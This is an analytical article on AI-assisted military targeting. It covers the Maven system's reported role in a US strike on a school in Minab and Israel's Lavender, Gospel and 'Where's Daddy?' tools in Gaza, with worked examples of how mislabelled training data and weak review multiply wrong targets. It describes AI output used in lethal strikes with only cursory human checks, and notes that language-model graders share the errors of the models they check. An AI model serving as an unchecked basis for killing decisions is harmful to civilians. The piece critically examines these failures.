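The Post had already reported on March 11 that Maven suggested targets for the Iran operation, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. None of the more than a dozen people the Post spoke to connected Maven to this school. Bloomberg reported that connection in a later investigation, which EconoTimes summarized on October 23. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the military's internal review, said that military records still labeled the site as a Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day.

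This is the best-supported account of AI's role in the strike. It fits the DIA's label, the Post's description of Maven and the age of the record, and it comes from people closer to the inquiry than Semafor's sources appear to have been. It also describes a clear case of error propagation. No published account gives the school's rank or explains how Maven calculated it, so it is impossible to tell whether the software moved the school up the list or merely kept it in a group that officers intended to strike anyway.

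The charge that reliance on Maven replaced checking is more serious and harder to establish. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported on October 15 that the unpublished inquiry blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. In the EconoTimes summary, the sources also said that some people at Central Command had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, and that the software had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

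Faster work could have unintentionally removed a check. An officer who spends hours assembling a list by hand has to open each record and may notice an old date or an odd photograph. When software assembles the list, the officer sees the finished version and may not open the records. Livingstone also reports that Claude drafted legal justifications for the strikes. If it drafted one for the school, that draft would have relied on the same label as the recommendation, and a hurried reader could have mistaken it for further support.

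However, people had reviewed the building repeatedly over several years without correcting the label, and trust in Maven's recommendations for the Iran war cannot explain those earlier failures. At most, it explains why the staff missed their last chance to catch the error. The staff in 1999 also missed their last chance, without using any such software.

CNN's account also doesn't fit well with the charge of overreliance. People who trust a machine too much don't doubt its output, but the commanders in Cohen's report had a warning and went ahead because they wanted targets quickly. Both accounts could be true of different people, if commanders dismissed the alerts and junior staff then assumed that anything Maven recommended was sound. The two problems would need different remedies, because training people to question software would do little about a commander who already knows that the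 data is old.

A record of who saw the alert for this building and what Maven displayed beside its recommendation would help settle the matter, especially if it showed whether the display included the date of the underlying imagery.

A person can order a strike without checking the target record, so statements that a human made the final decision do not settle what went wrong in Minab. Cooper said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot, and the retired general David Petraeus said on October 23 that he believed a person had made the decision in Minab. Bloomberg did not report otherwise.

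Several large news organizations now give broadly similar accounts, but these are not fully independent. The New York Times relied on people briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings, and Bloomberg on people involved in the internal review. CNN's and the Post's anonymous sources may have drawn on the same material. Satellite images, archived web pages and video independently support the accounts of the building's history and the type of missile. The only public evidence of Maven's part in the strike is what anonymous sources have told reporters.

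### The unpublished inquiry

Staff completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week of the strike, according to Cohen, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

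A US official's explanation to CNN was that the Pentagon had given a separate investigation to a general from outside Central Command and wanted to keep that work away from agencies with a possible role in the strike. This is a reasonable concern, since the DIA had supplied the label. But one of CNN's sources said that the two reviews could have run at the same time and that the Pentagon was "in damage control". In 2025 a third-stage assessment by the DIA contradicted Trump's claims about American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

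The general submitted findings in April. Central Command then held on to them and let only a handful of officers see what the interviews with service members had revealed. CNN's sources thought commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran could have used the interviews to avoid similar mistakes. The US official attributed the delay to the case itself, saying the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

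The government disclosed little publicly. On July 13, more than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified version of the findings, and the Pentagon replied that the investigation was "ongoing". That month, Trump told Fox News he doubted there could be a conclusive report, but said old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible. The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no answer, according to Shalev. In September, the mission concluded that the school had been "clearly identifiable" and that the strike may have been a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

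Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth on October 13 when the inquiry would be released. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that it had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until after the midterm elections on November 3 at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December. On December 6, *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported a lawsuit over the strike.

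## What did Israel's target recommendation systems in Gaza learn from their labels?

The school in Minab was already in an American database when Maven reportedly recommended it. Lavender, the program that reportedly rated people in Gaza as likely militants, could also recommend people no analyst had investigated. Its recommendations therefore depended on whom the Israeli military had already labeled as militants.

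Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. His article *‘Lavender’* (2024) appeared in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. All six officers had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of October 7, 2023, and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. The Israeli military rejects much of what they said.

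### From known militants to a score

In Israel's earlier wars, the officers said, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the military could kill at home. Analysts cross-checked the evidence of his rank, found his address and phone number, and worked out when he was home. They could do this for a few dozen people. After October 7, the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target. But a senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were.

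Lavender was supposed to find operatives of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The military gave it data on known operatives, and an algorithm learned which features they had in common, such as their contacts or how they used their phones. It then looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

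Human Rights Watch (2024) found a more technical description in a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The organization believes the tool he described was either Lavender or a related tool built on the same technology. The tool used "positive unlabeled learning", in which people label examples of what they are looking for, here militants, and leave everyone else unlabeled, including confirmed civilians. So if a rescue worker is labeled a militant, the training data contain no other rescue worker labeled as a civilian.

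The examples were also probably unrepresentative of the junior members the software had to find. They were militants Israel already knew about, perhaps because they were senior or had done something to attract attention, and junior members may have behaved quite differently.

Nobody outside the military can know all the features Lavender used. Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, gave some examples in a 2021 book about a very similar "target machine", including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. In 2025, an intelligence officer told the Associated Press (AP) that the score also used intercepted calls and family trees, for instance whether someone's father was a known militant who had been in prison.

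War alone can produce some of these features. On October 13, 2023, Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, after which a new address was weak evidence that someone was a militant. People also lost their phones or gave them to relatives. If Lavender used such features and took in wartime data, being displaced could have raised a person's score. Engineers may have allowed for this. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports that Unit 8200 refined the algorithm in the first weeks of the war, but not what the unit changed.

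### Who counted as an operative?

One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included civil defense workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. He did not consider the ministry's employees militants. Hamas also governed Gaza, so many people worked for it without belonging to its military wing.

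The storehouse entry in the first section became wrong because nobody updated it. In Gaza, the records may have been up to date, but somebody apparently chose a broad definition of "operative" or never settled on one. Updating the data would not have fixed that.

The source added that the labels were a problem even for someone who thinks these employees deserve to be killed, because the employees' calls and contacts look like those of civilians. A rescue worker presumably talks to hospitals and other rescuers all day. If he is one of the training examples, the software may begin to treat calls to hospitals as a sign of militancy and give higher scores to people who have nothing to do with Hamas.

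The number of such labels is unclear. The Guardian notes that the officers' accounts lack details about the specific kinds of training data. A dozen civil defense workers among thousands of fighters might have made little difference, but several hundred could have mattered a lot.

The meaning of "operative" also shifted when officers used the scores. B. said the number of people marked "changed all the time" because it depended on where the military set the threshold. When the definition was broader, the software also marked police officers and civil defense staff, on whom B. thought it would be a shame to waste bombs. On days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. B. said officers were constantly pressured and shouted at to find more targets. Another source asked whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or one who has left the group, counts as an operative.

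Lowering the threshold lets in people who resemble the examples less, and officers can raise it again the next day. The labels determine what the software treats as a resemblance. If civil defense workers are among the examples, their colleagues may score high enough to pass even a strict threshold. Either a low threshold or the labels could have caused what B. saw.

Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. The Guardian reported that American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Even if the list included all 30,000, it would also have included 7,000 other people. Some of them were presumably in Islamic Jihad, which the list also covered, and the estimates may have been too low. Still, the gap suggests a broad definition of a militant. The 37,000 figure is the number of people marked, not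 the number attacked. The military denied that such a kill list exists.

### Phones that changed hands

Lavender scored people, but much of its data came from phones. The officers said it sometimes flagged a person whose device had once belonged to a Hamas operative, because it attributed the operative's history to the new owner. It also flagged militants' relatives and people who shared an operative's name and nickname.

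The military also hit the wrong people when Lavender had marked a man correctly but he had since given his phone to his son, his older brother or someone else. It bombed the new holder at home with his family. B. said this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. In such a case the label "militant" could be accurate, but the link between the man and the phone was out of date. The record of the Minab school had also gone out of date, though over years rather than days or weeks.

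If B. is right about the proportions, cleaner training labels would have prevented only a minority of the mistakes. But B. could count only the mistakes that somebody discovered. The military may learn that a phone had changed hands when the real target is found alive. A policeman whom the software wrongly scored as a militant is likely to be recorded as a dead militant, so errors from bad labels would be harder to discover.

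### How the military arrived at 90%

According to Abraham, the military at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked. They concluded that Lavender was 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved its sweeping use. After that, the sources said, officers were essentially supposed to treat its output as an order, and they did not have to check why the software had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

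The figure measures precision, the share of marked people whom the software marked correctly. It does not measure how many militants Lavender missed. The sample of 300 people was large enough that chance would shift the result by only about three or four percentage points either way.

A more serious problem is that the checkers may have defined a correct identification too loosely. "Affiliation with Hamas" is broader than membership in its military wing and could include a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the team that trained Lavender, they would have counted the clerk as correctly identified, repeating the labeling error instead of exposing it. The database review before the Belgrade bombing missed an error in a similar way, because it compared two sets of coordinates that came from the same guess. It is also unclear what evidence the checkers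 used. If they looked at the same contacts and intercepts as the software, the same coincidences could have misled them.

The result also applied to only one threshold at one time, and precision would probably have fallen whenever officers lowered that threshold. Even if the 10% error rate was accurate, it would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked people on a list of 37,000.

Some officers defended this. One said that checking every junior militant was not worth the staff time in a war, and that the military had to accept the margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point, because angry and grieving people also choose the wrong targets. But to compare the two, we would need the error rate of officers working without Lavender, which nobody seems to have published. People also labeled the examples Lavender learned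 from, and someone decided to count civil defense workers as operatives.

### Twenty seconds and a man's voice

For junior targets, the sources said, the only remaining human check of identity was an officer confirming that the target was male, on the assumption that the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women. B. said he spent "20 seconds" on each target at this stage, did dozens a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

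The 20 seconds is one officer's estimate for one stage between marking a man and bombing him. An assessment of likely civilian deaths still followed. Two sources said that in this assessment the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant during the first weeks of the war.

B. said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. An officer who listened could discover that a phone had passed to the target's wife, but not that it had passed to his brother. The check also wouldn't remove a policeman or a rescue worker from the list. A woman's voice was good evidence of an error in the data, and for every woman officers took off the list, a man with the same kind of error in his file may have stayed on it.

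### The Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. By mid-December 2023, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said AI had selected many of them, and that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably learns the same way as Lavender, though much less is known about it.

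A building can get a wrong label because of who owns it. A soldier who worked with the targeting systems told the AP that AI might flag a house because its owner has links to Hamas, even if he lives elsewhere. The soldier said people must confirm who is inside before a strike.

Media reports also describe "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacked to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. These raise a different objection, which is that somebody made tower blocks a category of target. Software that picks out a tower block for this purpose may have labeled it correctly.

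"Where's Daddy?" reportedly tracks the phones of people the military has already marked and alerts an officer when one of those people enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details.

One of Abraham's sources described copying hundreds of names from the target lists into the tracking software and waiting to see whom they could kill. Another said he once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. A doubtful label could therefore move from one program to the next without anyone looking at it again.

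The tracking software also made errors because its location data was stale or imprecise, and better labels would not have prevented them. Human Rights Watch argues that phone data alone cannot reliably place a particular person in a particular building, and that power cuts and damage to Gaza's network made location estimates from cell towers less accurate. Abraham's sources said that the military several times bombed a house at night when the target was not in it, because officers had not verified his location in real time.

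### A mistranslation and an exam list

Errors could also enter before anyone scored or labeled a person. The Israeli military uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, according to an intelligence officer cited in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), a shorter version of the AP investigation. Staff can then cross-check the results with the military's own targeting systems.

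The longer AP version describes a translation error that could have put people who were merely talking about payments on target lists. The Arabic word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade also means "payment", and the machine once translated it wrongly. Although the military says that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated conversation used to identify a target, the person who verified this translation did not notice the mistake at first. An officer who happened to be there caught it.

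The same officer described a spreadsheet, titled "finals" in Arabic, that listed at least 1,000 students taking exams in one area of Gaza. It was the only incriminating evidence attached to several people's profiles. The AP writes that the system had misidentified the students as potential militants. The officer said that he caught this error too, and that "those Palestinians" could otherwise have been wrongly flagged.

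The AP's account of the 1,000 students comes from one officer, and it does not say that they were on a kill list. The people at risk may have been all the students or only those with the file in their profiles. The AP did not report that anyone was attacked because of the list, or that Lavender was the system involved. The officer also said he had seen targeting mistakes that relied on bad translations. This is a stronger claim because it concerns mistakes that actually happened, but the AP gives no case in which such a mistake led to a strike.

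The AP notes that Whisper, an OpenAI speech model, is known to invent text nobody said. This is concerning, though the company data the reporters saw did not show which OpenAI models the military used. Microsoft later said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*). That is hard to reconcile with the officer's account, unless Microsoft cannot see what customers do with translated calls.

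### The Israeli military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database" that analysts use to cross-reference intelligence sources and keep information about the military operatives of terrorist organizations up to date. The IDF said the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. It also said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one.

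The IDF also said that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and further restrictions in the directives. Under the directives, commanders must weigh the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually rather than by category. The IDF said that Hamas operates from homes, hospitals and schools, that members of its military wing are lawful targets, and that most of the munitions in IDF strikes are precision-guided. It rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

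The military also argues that its tools protect civilians. It told the AP that they produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy", and have often minimized civilian casualties. It said in a statement to The Washington Post, which the NZ Herald reprinted, that the process becomes more accurate as it gets better at compiling information. This is plausible in principle, because an analyst who sees that two sources give different addresses for the same man can prevent a strike on the wrong house.

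The military's statement describes the human review that its directives require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did. These accounts could both be true if some units ignored the rules. But the sources also said that the army itself had approved the use of Lavender's lists without independent checks, which contradicts the military's account.

The military's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is its least convincing claim, because one of its own officers described such a tool. Abraham obtained footage and slides of the lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200. The slides showed software that learned the features of known operatives and rated other Palestinians by their similarity to those operatives. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said. He also stressed that people make the final decisions, which supports the military on that point.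 A ranking of people by their likelihood of being militants is still a prediction, even if analysts use it only to decide where to look.

### What rests on anonymous testimony

The 37,000 figure, the sample behind the 90%, the 20 seconds and the description of the training data all come from anonymous officers. Abraham gave the Guardian the same six officers' accounts before publication, so counting its report as a second confirmation would be circular reporting. The AP's interviews are better evidence that a score existed, though some of its anonymous sources may also have spoken to Abraham.

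The six officers disagreed on some points. One, whom Abraham calls E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. The army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and another source said it took a few weeks to add everyone on them to the tracking software. If E. is right, much of the bombing of junior militants happened before the 90% figure could have justified it. The officers may have served in different units and seen different things.

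The AP's sources also described more checking than B. did. At least one officer opened files, doubted what he found and stopped errors. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the reserves, told the AP that a team of up to 20 people used to need a day or more to approve one airstrike, and that with AI the military approves hundreds a week. His account fits B.'s description of the pace but does not show how long anyone spent on a single file.

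Even when the military admits that a strike went wrong, it can be hard to trace the error to a label. In November 2023, an Israeli airstrike in southern Lebanon hit a car and killed three girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that AI had probably pinpointed a house, and that the mistake could have been faulty information about the house or a strike on the wrong vehicle. The military denied using AI during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

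*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, holds that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems, but concludes from the available evidence that the tools served speed more than accuracy. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was more cautious, telling The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. He is right that people chose the threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths. But they also chose the labels, and a model trained on bad labels can apply them to thousands of other people while working as designed.

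More recent work focuses on the scale of the killing. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* recounts a 2025 investigation that Abraham worked on, which reported that five in six of the Palestinians killed in the first 19 months of the war were civilians, according to classified Israeli data. That proportion doesn't measure Lavender's precision. One of the officers Abraham interviewed gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians. If a bomb killed them all, 91% of the dead would be civilians, even though the software had labeled the operative correctly.

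## How can a ranking system turn a few wrong labels into many wrong targets?

A wrong label in a target database usually leads to one wrong strike at most, while a wrong label in a training set can lead to many. Armed forces publish few of the figures needed to calculate either effect, so the worked examples use invented numbers. Most research on label errors also uses civilian data, such as photographs, medical scans and customer messages, so applying it to targeting is an inference.

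### Wrong records and the checks on them

In an invented example, a database holds 10,000 target records, 2% of them wrong. A ranking system puts forward 1,000 of these records, and the military strikes all 1,000 targets. If errors are as common among the chosen records as among the rest, 20 of the strikes will hit a wrong target. The software hasn't raised the error rate, since staff working by hand from the same database would also be wrong 2% of the time. But if the staff could prepare only 50 targets in the same period, one strike would hit a wrong target instead of 20.

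The assumption that mistakes are equally common among chosen and unchosen records may be too optimistic, because a ranking that favors fixed sites with full folders will also tend to favor old records, which have had more time to go out of date. If wrong records were twice as likely as sound ones to be chosen, the expected number of wrong strikes would rise from 20 to about 39.

If two reviewers each catch 90% of wrong records and their mistakes are independent, the first leaves two of the 20 errors and the second leaves 0.2 on average, or one wrong strike in every 5,000 targets. But if both reviewers compare the target with the same stale record, neither can see anything wrong, and all 20 errors remain even though the folder still contains two approvals.

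The number of wrong strikes depends on how often the second reviewer misses an error that the first has already missed. If the reviewers are independent, this is 10%. If they share some of their sources, it might be 50%, which would leave one wrong strike instead of 0.2. The 90% catch rate can also mislead. A reviewer may reach it by catching typing errors and misplaced coordinates but still miss every building that has changed hands, because the evidence of the change is in a file the reviewer never opens.

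Using AI models as the extra reviewers may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that two models that were both wrong on legal questions gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of those questions, but a majority vote of the 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. These studies used exam questions, not target records, but the results suggest that agreement among several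 models would be weak evidence for a target, especially if they all read the same folder.

### A few members among many people

When software scores people, the most useful measure for anyone reviewing its list is precision, which Foody and Huang (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, define as true positives divided by all positives. Written out, it is:

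precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of the population who really belong to the armed group, d is the detection rate (the share of members the software marks), and f is the false alarm rate (the share of non-members it marks).

Suppose 30,000 of 500,000 people are members, so p is 6%. These numbers are also invented, though the first is close to prewar estimates for Hamas's military wing. With a detection rate of 90%, the software marks 27,000 members. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it also marks 4,700 of the 470,000 civilians, so its precision is 27,000 out of 31,700, or 85%. If the false alarm rate is 5% instead, it marks 23,500 civilians and precision falls to 53%. The software would then classify 95% of civilians and 90% of members correctly, but almost half of the people it marked would be civilians, because civilians outnumber members by more than 15 to one.

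The false alarm rate, which is the share of civilians the software marks, is easy to confuse with the share of the list that is wrong. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* refers to Lavender's "10% false positive rate", but in the reported check, 10% of the people marked had been marked wrongly. A 10% false alarm rate in the invented population would have meant 47,000 civilians marked and a precision of about 36%.

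Precision gets much worse when the people sought are rarer. Leaked NSA slides describe SKYNET, an experimental program that looked for al-Qaeda couriers by their phone use. It started from the phones of seven known couriers and scored about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan. One version missed half of the couriers and had a false alarm rate of 0.18%. That rate could mean mislabeling about 99,000 people, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016).

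The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, which is still about 4,400 phones. If 1,000 phones in Pakistan had belonged to couriers (an invented number), this version would have found 500 of them, and about nine in ten of the phones it flagged would have belonged to people who weren't couriers. According to Nextgov, the system apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often traveled to conflict areas to report. The slides do not show that the United States attacked anyone because of a score.

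Low precision is acceptable for some purposes. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), on software that looks for malicious computer commands, reports far more false alarms than expected, for this same reason, but still concludes that analysts should sift through extra alerts rather than risk missing an attack. The same reasoning could justify a long list of people to investigate, but not sending that list to the officers who plan strikes before anyone has investigated the people on it.

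### From 200 wrong examples to 6,000 wrong names

So far, the examples of militants used to train the software have been correct. Suppose instead that 200 of the 2,000 people labeled as militants in the training data are rescue workers, and that the rescue service employs 20,000 of the civilians in the same population. If the software treats signs of rescue work as signs of militancy and marks 30% of the service, it marks 6,000 rescuers, or 30 for each wrong label. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it also marks 4,500 of the other 450,000 civilians. The list now contains 27,000 militants and 10,500 civilians, and precision has fallen from 85% to 72%.

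The 30% is an assumption, but a rough calculation shows why rescuers would score too high. Human Rights Watch links Lavender to positive unlabeled learning, a method in which software can estimate how often people with certain features have the label. In this example, 1,800 of 30,000 real members have it, or 6%, compared with 200 of 20,000 rescuers, or 1%. A standard correction divides a group's rate by the rate for members, so the average rescuer seems to have a one in six chance of being a member, when the true chance is zero. A rescuer who has also changed phones or fled to a new address will score higher and may cross the threshold.

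If the same 200 wrong labels were scattered at random over all 470,000 civilians, only 0.04% of civilians would be mislabeled. The average civilian would seem to have a 0.7% chance of being a militant, and hardly anyone's score would change. The wrong rescuer labels do more harm because they are concentrated in a group the software can recognize.

The correction also depends on knowing how many members there are, and an army that doesn't know who the junior members are probably doesn't know their number very well either. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) explains that recovering the true probabilities requires knowing the share of positives among the unlabeled cases, and that much of the theory for estimating this share assumes the labeled positives are correct.

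### Labels that exist because somebody looked

Even correct labels can mislead if people chose which cases to label. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes a common assumption in this kind of learning, that the labeled positives have the same mix of features as the unlabeled positives. Lavender's training examples probably did not fit this assumption, because they were militants Israel already knew about.

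Researchers call a related difficulty the selective labels problem, in which someone's earlier decision determines whether the truth about a case is ever recorded. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data estimates how likely an outcome is for people a human has already selected, instead of the intended estimate for people in general.

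A ranking system can greatly overestimate the number of militants even when every label it is trained on is correct. Suppose informants name 1,000 people who happen to own two phones, and analysts investigate them and find that 400 are militants. If the software has data on the phones but not on the informants' tips, it may give anyone with two phones a 40% chance of being a militant. Across 50,000 other owners of two phones, whom no informant has named, that would imply 20,000 militants. If the true rate in that group is 2%, there are 1,000.

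More data of the same kind would not help, because the tips would still be missing from it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers, such as judges, who see information that the algorithm lacks. In that case, the data may only narrow the algorithm's performance to a range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) offers a partial remedy by comparing decision-makers with different habits, since one may label a person whom another would have passed over. This could work in targeting if an agency assigned similar cases to its analysts more or less at random. An agency that gives each analyst a district or network to follow would not have such data.

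### When random mistakes do little harm

The standard model of label noise is a table, called a transition matrix, which gives the chance of each possible label for each true category. With only two categories, two numbers are enough. Let a be the chance that labelers call a civilian a militant, and b the chance that they call a militant a civilian or leave him unlabeled. If a certain kind of person has a probability q of being a militant, the chance that such a person is labeled a militant is:

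a + (1 − a − b) × q

This rises with q as long as a and b add up to less than 1, a condition that *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) also sets. So if a and b are the same for everyone and there is enough data, a ranking based on the noisy labels puts people in the same order as one based on the true labels, but the scores change. With a at 1% and b at 30%, a score of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 71%, so anyone who treats the scores as true probabilities will set the wrong threshold.

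The rescuers break this rule, because a is 1% for them and zero for other civilians. In that example, a rescuer who is certainly not a militant gets the same rank as another person who has a one in six chance of being one. Researchers call this kind of label noise instance-dependent. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, consider it more realistic than constant rates, because people mislabel ambiguous cases more often than easy ones. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) reports that researchers still usually assume constant rates within each category, and that methods based on this assumption have worked even where the noise may vary between cases.

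*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proved that if wrong labels fall evenly on the other categories, a learner with enough data can ignore the noise and still approach the best possible accuracy, as long as the true label remains more common than any other. With ten categories, almost 90% of the labels could be wrong, and with two categories, almost half. But when a wrong label has become the most common one for some kind of case, no method that uses only the noisy labels can reliably recover the truth. If most records of harborside cold stores mislabel them as naval storage, adding more records of the same quality will only make the model more confident in that error.

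Real human errors may be milder than this suggests. In one set of small photographs, about 40% of the labels in the worst version were wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimated that wrong labels dominated for at most 4% of the images. A simple classifier built on image features learned without those labels still reached about 96% accuracy. Large networks trained directly on wrong labels did worse because they fitted the mistakes too. These results are reassuring for a target database whose errors are unrelated slips by many tired analysts, but less so if the analysts share a definition of "operative" that includes civil defense workers.

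A small experiment compared the two kinds of error directly. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model to sort messages, such as support tickets, after deliberately corrupting some of its labels. They tested it on messages with uncorrupted labels:

| Wrong labels in the training data | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | −0.2 points |
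| 20%, at random | −3.4 points |
| 40%, at random | −8.7 points |
| 20%, each replaced by the option most easily confused with it | −7.4 points |

At the same 20% rate, systematic errors caused more than twice as large a loss as random errors. Each result comes from a single training run, and the 10% result is compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points. Khan and Misri chose the confusable options by looking at the test messages, which may have exaggerated the difference.

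Islam and colleagues degraded images with blur, fog and other effects and had a group of models label them. When the images were heavily degraded, the models tended to label photographs of many different things "frog". When around 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong, models trained on them did about as well as models trained on an older benchmark with similar error rates. At higher rates, some methods designed to cope with wrong labels failed in ways that the older benchmark had not revealed. If the same happens with satellite images, models could put unclear buildings of many kinds into one category, such as storage.

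A second label may not fix such errors. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) describes repeating the labeling process ten times. Uniform noise corrupted different cases each time, but the instance-dependent noise, which a language model generated, kept corrupting the same ones. Analysts with the same training and the same photographs might also repeatedly mislabel the same cases.

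The closest parallel to the rescue service is a study of breast scans. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognize dense breast tissue, after relabeling some dense scans as not dense in only one group of patients. When that group was patients scanned on Fujifilm machines, who made up less than 3% of the data, the model's detection rate for them fell from 92% to 75% and hardly changed for the rest. When they chose the group at random, so that the model couldn't recognize it, the detection rate hardly changed for anyone, as long as they set the model's threshold with correct labels.

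This suggests that mislabeling is most dangerous for a civilian group whose data look distinctive, such as rescuers. Stanley and colleagues changed positive labels to negative, so their model missed cases. By the same logic, the opposite error of labeling civilians as militants should cause false alarms in the affected group, but their experiment did not test this.

### What a sampled 90% can show

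Testing software against flawed labels can make it look either better or worse than it is. Suppose the software's true precision is 85%, and the people checking its list make mistakes unrelated to the software's, misjudging 10% of the correct names and 10% of the wrong ones. They will accept 76.5% of the list correctly and another 1.5% by mistake, for a measured precision of 78%, seven points below the true figure.

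Measured accuracy is too high when the checkers make the same mistakes as the software, as Foody and Huang also found in simulations. In the rescue example, checkers who count rescuers as militants would approve 27,000 members and 6,000 rescuers on a list of 37,500. They would report 88% precision, but the true figure is 72%. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical medical example of the same effect, in which a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96% when doctors compare it with another test that tends to miss the same patients.

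An AI checker can have this problem too. Kim and colleagues used language models to grade other models and found that each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

When a check measures 90% precision, the true precision depends on how many wrong names the checkers accept. If they never reject a correct name but accept a share s of the wrong ones, the true precision is (0.9 − s) / (1 − s). That is 90% if they accept no wrong names, 80% if they accept half of them, and only 50% if they accept four in five. The reported check of Lavender gives no value for s, so the true precision can't be worked out from the 90% alone. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would reduce chance variation but not change s.

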